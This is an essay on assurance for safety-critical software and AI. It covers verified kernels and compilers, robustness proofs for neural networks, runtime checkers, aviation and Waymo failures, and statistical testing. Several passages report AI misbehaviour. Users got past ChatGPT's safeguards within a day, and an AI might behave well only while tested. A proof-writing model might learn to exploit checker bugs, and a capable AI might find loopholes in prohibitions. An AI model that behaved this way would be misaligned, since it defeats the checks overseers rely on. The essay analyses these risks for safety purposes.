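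seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* names the remaining gaps. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the correct working of the hardware. It also assumes that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory directly. A separate proof that secrets do not leak between programs ignores what an attacker could learn by timing the kernel's operations. Some gaps have closed with more work. For about two more person-years, the team extended the proof from the C code to the processor instructions that a compiler makes from it, so on some processors users no longer have to trust the compiler.

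Proof also deals with repairs that add new faults, a problem that limits debugging. After every change to seL4, a computer rechecks the proofs and shows which ones no longer hold. The effort needed to restore them varies a lot. Small optimisations that took a day to program took two or three days to verify. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of the code but broke many invariants, and reproving the kernel took about a person-year.

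### A compiler and the bugs around its proof

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into processor instructions, and a fault in it can turn a correct program into a faulty one. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. The proof applies whenever compilation succeeds and the original program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined. According to AbsInt, which sells CompCert, the proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years.

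In 2011, researchers tested several C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found no errors in the central, optimising stages of CompCert after six years of processor time, but found errors in those stages of every other compiler they tried. CompCert has had bugs, however. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) catalogues them and traces them to the parts around the proof. For example, the proved part of the compiler produces some compound instructions, which an unproved part expands into real ones. A mistaken test in the expansion of "copy this block of memory" led to wrong code on four types of processor, with no warning to the user.

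Framatome, which makes control systems for nuclear plants, uses CompCert for software that shuts reactors down. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the chain of tools. Engineers draw the control logic as a diagram, and a program turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no source code with the first, checks that the C matches the diagram, and then CompCert compiles it. The step that expands the memory copy instruction had once silently produced wrong code. To make copying faster, Berard and Kreckel wrote a new expansion in a research version of CompCert and proved it correct.

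This is how effort is supposed to work under claim A. Someone finds a gap in the proof and spends the resources to close it. The CompCert project also reports progress on claim B. In March 2026 it announced that AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, had qualified the compiler for an onboard computer in ATR 42 and 72 airliners. This was the first time that using CompCert counted towards compliance with DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Even with a proof, qualification took what the project called "a huge effort" and came 18 years after CompCert's first public release.

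### Wrong proofs and wrong descriptions

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. One is that proofs can contain mistakes, whether people or software write them. An engineer who discovers that a proof is wrong learns nothing about how often the program fails, which might be hardly ever or every day.

Proof checkers have largely solved this problem. Coq, the one that CompCert uses, passes every proof through a small central program that accepts or rejects it. The tools that help people find proofs can therefore be complicated and unreliable, because the central program still checks what they produce. That program has faults too, and users have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. But a bug would do harm only if it let through a false statement about CompCert that its developers believed, and if the resulting error was too rare for tests to catch.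 Monniaux and Boulmé think this is highly unlikely to happen by accident, and the bugs they found in CompCert were elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini themselves expected better techniques to reduce the problem greatly.

They considered their other objection more fundamental. A proof is about a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Bridge builders deal with this problem by making beams thicker than their calculations require, which covers many small errors at once. Software engineers cannot protect themselves in the same way because programs have no general equivalent of thickness.

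CompCert's proof, for example, relies on a list of the storage locations that each compound instruction overwrites. Monniaux and Boulmé report that this list was wrong for several types of processor. The mistakes seem to have done no harm because the compiler happened not to keep anything important in those locations. But a programmer could have added an improvement that stored important values there, proved it correct, and produced a compiler that generated wrong code. No proof checker could have caught this, since every step of the proof would have followed correctly from a false premise.

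The braking controller that treats hills as flat has the same problem. If its specification contains the formula for level track, a programmer can prove that the software follows the specification, and the train will still overrun. Some real accidents have involved systems that did exactly what their specifications required.

Even when a proof describes the software correctly, the hardware can still fail. Suppose a stray particle corrupts a critical value in memory once in ten million hours of operation. However good the proof is, the failure rate from this cause stays at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the aviation limit, until someone pays for error-correcting memory or a second computer. An owner who has a proof still needs to spend money, but can spend it on the faults the proof doesn't cover.

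In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Kernels and compilers now seem to come close. They are favourable cases because they handle data inside a computer, and a specification can describe most of that work exactly. A braking controller's specification also has to describe the track and the weather.

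### Proofs about neural networks

Since nobody can write a formal specification for recognising pedestrians, researchers prove narrower properties of neural networks. The most common is *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For a given image, researchers try to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than some amount ε. Robustness matters because an attacker can often make a network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice.

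Many networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive (on) and otherwise output zero (off). As long as no unit switches between these states, the network is one linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed how to rule out most patterns without examining each one, and proved properties of networks of this size that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

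Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead of following every pattern. Suppose two units output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Such a method often fails to prove true claims, though it never proves a false one. Better versions track how units depend on each other and can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for small values of ε.

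Researchers can go further if they settle for a statistical guarantee. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) added random noise to many copies of an image and took the network's most common answer. For 49 percent of photographs from the large ImageNet collection, they could guarantee a correct answer that would stay the same under any change with a total size below 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical image for such a network, would shift each number by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

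Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that robustness has so far been guaranteed only for fairly simple systems, and not, for example, for a self-driving car's object detector. They also point out that robustness is not what we want. A network that labels a pedestrian as a shadow, and keeps doing so when the picture changes slightly, is robust. More computing power can extend robustness proofs to larger networks, but those proofs still wouldn't show that a network perceives accurately.

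### A small checker around a learned component

An engineer who cannot prove anything useful about a network can sometimes put a small, conventional program around it and prove that program correct instead. The network controls the system, and the program overrides it when the result would be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach. Examples include a railway controller that brakes when an AI driver misjudges a signal and a program that keeps a drone inside a permitted area.

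Suppose the drone flies at no more than 20 metres per second and can slow down by at least 4 metres per second squared. Its measured position is at most 5 metres off, and the checker needs up to half a second to take over. In that half second the drone covers at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres, and it then needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the checker takes over as soon as the measured distance to the boundary falls to

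10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres

the drone always stops inside. The proof says nothing about the network, which could steer straight at the boundary every time. It depends on the four numbers, and an engineer can measure those with ordinary instruments, allowing for the strongest wind in which the drone may fly.

The running checker must also match its written description. *Copilot* is a language for writing programs that monitor other systems while they run, and CopilotVerifier proves that the C code Copilot generates matches the original description. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) explains that CopilotVerifier still relies on an ordinary compiler. The tool's developers plan to revisit CompCert, which could remove that dependence.

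For a self-driving car, the same calculation needs the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The braking part is as easy to prove as the drone's, but the car uses machine learning to recognise the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish systems whose checker can sense everything it needs by conventional means from those whose checker relies on a learned component. If the learned component misses a pedestrian, a checker that relies on it will wrongly conclude that the road is clear, even though its calculation is correct.

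In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car's software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and the classification changed so often that the software never determined her path. A checker that used the same perception output would have had no reliable path for her to compare with the car's planned path. Better ways of combining sensors now exist, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

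A simpler checker could brake for anything solid ahead. This would avoid most of the recognition problem but would help prevent only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against collisions from the side at junctions. A more sensitive checker would also brake more often without reason, which is dangerous in traffic.

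Sometimes the cheapest solution is to change what the system has to do. A driverless shuttle bus has to recognise pedestrians on a public street, but it hardly needs sophisticated perception on its own fenced track. The owner gets this safety by paying for the fence and giving up some of the bus's function, since it can serve fewer places.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They argue that tests cannot give enough confidence, since testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. An AI might also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

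Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The drone example has simple versions of all three. The formula for the drone's stopping distance is the world model, "stay inside the boundary" is the specification, and the short calculation serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for rules such as "never harm a person", which requires a definition of harm and a model of what happens to people when the AI acts. They admit that such terms are hard to define, and suggest using several specifications or world models at once to allow for doubt about which is right.

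Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative because it is not yet feasible to thoroughly understand how a machine learning system works. But a verifier could check each action before the AI carries it out, as the drone's checker does, without understanding how the AI chose it.

The world model is the harder part. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, or to overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. Andrew Dickson objected on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that most of the AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model physically. Littlewood and Strigini's point about descriptions applies much more strongly here than to a kernel. If a model leaves out a way to hurt people, the verifier will approve actions that hurt people in that way, and a capable AI searching for effective plans may be unusually good at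 finding such omissions. Overestimating the danger helps only with effects that someone has thought of. Taken far enough, it also forbids nearly every action, including useful ones.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. By 2026, engineers have only much narrower tools in service, namely kernels and compilers proved correct, and checkers for machines whose surroundings a few equations can describe. The general-purpose models on sale come with test results and safeguards, but not the kind of guarantee the paper defines. The proposal looks most promising for jobs between these extremes, such as controlling a power grid, where engineers already have good models of the system and can say what must never happen.

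### Can AI write the proofs?

Most of the cost of verification is skilled labour, so AI that writes proofs could make verification much cheaper. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs that met them, with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, which automates less of the proof. On pure verification tasks in Dafny, success had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

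Models have improved since then, so these figures are probably too low for 2026. But they measure success on short, separate problems, and most of the work on seL4's design went into invariants that connect the whole kernel. They also don't measure how much money AI could save. In Klein and colleagues' estimate for a new kernel, verification takes about six of the eight person-years, so even if AI did all of it for free, a verified kernel would still cost about a quarter as much as before.

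Users don't have to trust an AI that writes proofs, because the checker tests its proofs just as it tests a person's. But the occasional bug in a checker matters more here. Monniaux and Boulmé assume that CompCert's designers would not deliberately exploit such a bug, but a model trained to get its proofs accepted might learn to do so without anyone intending it, because training rewards any accepted proof, however the model obtained it. Adding a second, separately written checker would be an easy precaution.

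The specification needs more attention. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that returns the larger of two numbers, but specifies only that the result must be at least as large as both. A program that always returns 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number, meets this specification, and the checker would accept the one-line proof. Someone has to read the specification and notice that it never required the result to be one of the two numbers. For seL4, writing the abstract specification took about four person-months.

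## Failures that more of the same effort does not prevent

A specification can be wrong even if every expert who read it approved it. Better testing, more spare parts and stronger proofs then help to build the wrong system. The same kinds of effort do little against unforeseen situations or attackers who search for the one input that makes the system fail. Claim A may still hold in these cases, because someone can spend the money on better requirements or on keeping the system away from situations it can't handle. Complexity is a more serious problem for the claim, because safety measures can add to it.

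### The aircraft that had not yet landed

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The aircraft was in working order, and its braking logic worked as its designers had specified.

Pilots slow an airliner after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers. Reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers and spoilers can be deadly in flight. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 soon after take-off from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent them from deploying in flight, the A320's computers blocked both devices until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

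The rules appear in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The reversers worked only when each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes. The spoilers needed the same load, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots could not override either rule. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also depended on wheel speed.

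Other crews had reported windshear (a sudden change in the wind) near the runway, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. By the time they landed, the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still carrying most of the weight, and the wheels slid over water on the runway without spinning up. The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds later, after another 755 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The remaining runway was too short for the plane to stop.

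Three such computers with a voter would have made the same decision, and a proof that the software matched its specification would have been correct.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) modelled the landing to estimate where the aircraft would have stopped if one factor had been different.

| What changes | Distance from start of runway to stop |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,160 m |
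| Braking starts once one main leg and the nose wheel touch | 2,510 to 2,745 m |
| The tyres do not slide on the water | 2,350 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind stay within Lufthansa's limits | 2,225 m |

Any of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, so Leyman thought it pointless to single out one cause. The Warsaw commission blamed the crew's decisions first, and also cited the braking design for limiting what the crew could do.

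Leyman also calculated that the braking logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed 15 extra knots, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left a margin of only 3 knots for gusts. A programmer could have checked every line of the braking software without seeing this problem, because it arose partly from the speed allowance in the airline's manual.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, later argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen without any component failing, because safety depends on how the parts of a system, including people and organisations, affect each other. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a probe that NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.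 The jolt was normal for such legs, and the written requirements didn't specify that the software should ignore it.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In her method, called STPA, engineers first state what must never happen, then ask what follows if each command in the system is missing, unneeded, too early or too late. For the A320, they would ask how the spoilers could open too late, and then when the computers might treat a landed aircraft as flying. A plausible answer is a landing on a wet runway with one wing low. Several case studies report that STPA found dangers that older methods had missed. But its supporters carried out many of those studies, and nobody can count the dangers that every method missed.

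In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the specification required. They trace all these accidents to earlier steps, especially the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In each crash, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings, and the designers had not dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing.

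The claim that flawed requirements cause most of the remaining accidents partly reflects how people sort causes, since after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it. But if the claim is even roughly right, it matters for the budget, because when flawed requirements cause 95 percent of those accidents, software that implements its requirements without error prevents only the other 5 percent.

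### A very long list of surprises

Requirements for driving on public roads are especially hard to write. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues that much of the risk may come from situations that are each too rare for anyone to plan for but are common when taken together.

Suppose that once every million miles, a company's cars meet a situation they can't handle, and that its engineers fix each kind of surprise after it first happens. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At that pace, the cars would drive 104 million miles in a year and meet about 104 surprises. How much the fixes help depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

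| | 100 kinds of surprise | A million kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind happens once in | 100 million miles | 1 trillion miles |
| Surprises in the first year | about 104 | about 104 |
| Surprise rate after the fixes | 35% of the original | 99.99% of the original |

If there are 100 kinds of failure, the company cuts the failure rate by about two-thirds in a year. But if there are a million kinds, each one is rare, so removing even the 100 most common hardly changes the rate.

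The company can find out which column it is in by counting repeats. With 100 kinds, about 39 of the 104 surprises would be repeats. With a million kinds, there would almost certainly be none. Building on an idea of Alan Turing's, I. J. Good showed in 1953 that the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. With 100 kinds, about 37 of the 104 surprises, or 35 percent, would be of a kind that had appeared exactly once, which matches the table. Someone has to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, and a sofa on the road and a mattress on the road could reasonably count as one kind or two.

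That example also suggests a reply to Koopman. Engineers can handle many surprises with one fix, since a car that brakes for any large solid object needs no separate rule for sofas. Most surprises also do no harm if the car can stop safely. Koopman's argument is strong against a company that plans to become safe by correcting each mistake as it appears, but weaker when each improvement covers many situations.

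### One fault in 3,067 cars

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the change.

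All 3,067 driverless cars had the same fault, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of a traffic law doesn't spread to thousands of others within a month. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the resulting behaviour over about seven weeks, and of no collisions.

A test could easily have missed the fault. Waymo's head of safety said in January that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If they handled 2,000 a week in autumn 2025, there was about one citation for every 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 300 simulated buses would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of showing nothing wrong. The true violation rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

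A fault that every car shares can also be repaired in every car at once. Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, which nobody could do with 3,067 human drivers. But its cars kept passing school buses. When Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about a fix, she cited 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. Blad reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026.

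At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

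In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software repair was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The first repair was not enough, but continued effort may have worked in the end.

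Waymo handled two other problems in 2026 by limiting where its cars drove. Its software could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather limits while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice. NHTSA reported in another notice that Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones there. These restrictions can work before engineers understand every way the software might fail, but passengers get less service.

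### Attackers look for the rare input

Failure rates normally describe inputs that arise by chance. If a program fails on one input in a trillion and its users send it a billion ordinary requests a day, it will fail about once every three years. But an attacker who discovers the failing input can send it every day. The rate of harm then depends on how hard that input is to find, which may have little to do with how often it occurs in ordinary use.

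Redundancy also protects less well against an attacker. Two independent channels rarely fail together by chance, but someone who studies both can look for an input that defeats them at the same time.

Better defences do raise the attacker's costs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the defender cuts the chance per attempt to one in 10,000, that figure falls to about 10 percent, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts is back at 63 percent. Attempts often take little effort because a computer can make them automatically. An attacker who finds a method that works can also publish it.

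In 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reasoning models resist attacks better when they have more computing time before they answer. The success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. Extra time helped much less when the rules about what to refuse were ambiguous, because an attacker could present a harmful request as one the rules seemed to allow. Some attacks also made the models reason too little or use their time on unproductive reasoning.

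Later that year, Tong Wu and colleagues found similar gains in smaller models that anyone can download, but only when attackers couldn't see or use the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step was another chance to produce forbidden content. More computation seems to help when a model misapplies a clear rule, but an ambiguous rule is a faulty requirement that needs to be rewritten.

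### Accidents from complexity

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

The central argument of sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to step in. Perrow thought that nuclear power had both properties and that society should abandon it.

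The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, while one with 2,000 has almost two million. Safety devices are also parts, and they can cause failures themselves. In 1966, metal plates that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

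Accidents can be inevitable even if claim A is true, however, because any system with a constant accident rate above zero will have an accident if it runs for long enough. To refute A, Perrow would need to show that the rate cannot fall below some level, and his theory does not give one. Ordinary means might have prevented even the accident at Three Mile Island. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argues that poor management explains the accident better than complexity does.

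In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for evidence in the history of American nuclear weapons. He describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them before they took off.

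Sagan later described ways redundancy can backfire, besides the common-cause failures that limit voting computers. An extra guard can himself be a threat. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a team of five has a 0.5 percent chance of including one, and a team of 50 has a 4.9 percent chance. People may also be less careful when they know that others are checking. If an inspector working alone misses 10 percent of faults, two equally careful inspectors working independently together miss 1 percent. But if each relaxes and misses 40 percent, together they miss 16 percent. An organisation that feels well protected may also take more risks, for example by running its equipment faster.

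René Amalberti, a French physician who specialises in human error, argued in 2001 that safety work can harm systems that are already very safe. He wrote that when disasters happen less than about once in a million operations, they come from unusual combinations of small problems, each harmless on most days, and no longer from a single mistake that a new rule could forbid. Organisations still add rules after every accident and seldom remove old ones, so staff have more to follow and less practice in dealing with the unexpected.

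Amalberti argued mainly from experience in aviation, where accident rates seemed to have levelled off. The risk to airline passengers has since fallen about fivefold, so any minimum rate is lower than it appeared in 2001. He may still be right that particular rules do harm. A manager can test this by removing a rule, but in a very safe system any effect on accidents could take decades to show.

### Organisations with very few accidents

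In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began with the observation that some organisations run complex, dangerous systems for years with very few accidents, which seems to contradict Perrow. They and their colleagues studied these *high-reliability organisations* on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear plant. They found that several people watch each landing on a carrier's flight deck, and even a junior sailor can call it off. When the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and officers praise people who report their own mistakes.

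These habits partly address Sagan's concern, because inspectors are less likely to relax if they train together constantly and their colleagues expect them to speak up. The habits also suggest that an organisation can manage complexity with a different kind of effort from adding equipment or rules.

The evidence on both sides is thin. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and had few failed ones for comparison, so they could not tell which habits made the difference. An organisation that later had a disaster might have had most of the same habits. Sagan documented close calls, but his critics can count each one as a success because something prevented an accident. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't settle the matter either, because if the risk were 1 percent a year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of 50 years without one.

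Perrow describes features of the technology and the Berkeley group describes how people run it, so Bloomfield and Rushby seem right to call the two views complementary. An aircraft carrier's crew can wave off a doubtful landing and let the pilot try again, but the operators of an overheating reactor may not get a second attempt.

### Engineering without a full description

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, asks how much of this experience applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI researchers to adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields and write long, detailed specifications.

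Byrnes spent several years at a firm whose engineers built equipment such as guidance systems for nuclear missiles. Before they built anything, they knew exactly what it had to do and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They compared many test measurements with these predictions, so that any mismatch would show them what the models had left out. His colleagues' component for the Parker Solar Probe worked on its first flight through the Sun's outer atmosphere, although they could not have tested it there beforehand.

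Byrnes argues that nobody could describe an AGI's job in the same way. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, no one could have written down how to run its cloud computing business, because that business did not exist yet. Byrnes still thinks AI developers need the practices. He considers them the only way to have a chance of making something work the first time in a very new situation, and developers may not get a second attempt with AGI. He thinks they are nowhere near the understanding this requires.

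One reply was that engineers can use Leveson's methods to specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states that could lead to them, instead of specifying everything a system does. Byrnes had anticipated a version of this reply. He thinks a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the spirit of even one broad prohibition. The approach still helps with narrower systems, such as a drone that must stay inside a boundary, where engineers can state the forbidden outcome precisely.

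Another reader suggested first making AI highly reliable at small tasks, such as getting a model to succeed 99.99 percent of the time on a particular kind of request. Byrnes compared this to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track, which may fail when someone drives it fast in cold rain. A third reply proposed using many AIs to check each other, so that a few bad ones would do little harm, but copies of one model would share its faults, as Waymo's cars did.

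Byrnes also considers the objection that developers could learn by trial and error as AI gradually improves. Waymo's experience gives this some support. Nobody wrote a complete description of driving before its cars went onto public roads, and the company has corrected at least some of the cars' mistakes as they appeared. This worked because most of those mistakes did little damage and the cars drove on much the same roads the next day. An AI that gained the power to act against people's interests might leave them unable to correct it.

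## What testing and operation without failure can show

Engineers who cannot foresee every danger can still run the finished system and count its failures. Even if it never fails, the strength of the evidence depends on how long it ran. Showing that a system meets the strictest reliability targets would take hundreds of thousands of years of operation without failure.

### Three divided by the target

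Suppose a system fails at a constant rate r per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT), which shrinks as T grows. To rule out the rate r, an engineer can choose T so that a system this bad would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

If the system then runs for T hours without failing, the engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below r. For 99 percent confidence, T must be ln(100) / r, or about 4.6 / r. The table gives the times for units that run day and night.

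| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | One unit, 95% | Fleet of 1,000, 95% | Fleet of 1,000, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years | 526 years |

A rich company could perhaps test 1,000 units for 3.4 years, but 342 years is too long to wait to certify an airliner. Testing a million units would cut that to four months, but the world has far fewer airliners than that.

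For a system that acts only on demand, the same reasoning gives a required number of demands instead of hours. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) that claiming less than one failure in 10,000 demands with 95 percent confidence requires 30,000 demands without a failure, and 99 percent confidence requires 46,000. Drivers of the train fleet in the first example miss 500 braking points a year, so the fleet would take 60 years to produce 30,000 demands.

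"95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of r or worse has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It is easy to misread this as saying that 95 percent of the systems that pass are good enough. If manufacturers submitted 1,000 systems that all failed at exactly the rate r, about 50 would pass, and none of them would be good enough.

The test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22 percent chance of running for 3/r hours without a failure. Even one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate will not pass about one time in four. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a system far more reliable than required, or pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

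### What one failure costs

If failures occur at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing at most one in T hours is e^(−rT) × (1 + rT). This falls to 5 percent when T reaches 4.74/r, so a record with one failure has to be 58 percent longer than a failure-free record to support the same claim. Two failures raise the required time to 6.3/r, and ten raise it to 17/r. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single failure lengthens the test of one unit from 342,000 years to 542,000.

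The engineers have to decide beforehand how many failures they will accept. If they plan for none but extend the test to 4.74/r after seeing one, a system with a failure rate of exactly r has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

These figures assume that the engineers leave the fault in place. After a dangerous failure, they will nearly always repair it. The repaired program has no test record of its own, so a failure late in the test may force them to start again.

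### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, because it gives the probability of what people want to know about, a future failure. It starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. Take an observer who knows nothing about the system and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for the rate λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all these possible rates gives

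t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 99 percent chance of running for another ten, and only a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million. An even chance of running for another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free operation first.

An airline regulator would want much better odds than that. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime. For a 90 percent chance that a given system causes no catastrophe in that time, the ignorant observer would first need to see 900 million hours of faultless operation, which is the lifetime flying of nine such fleets.

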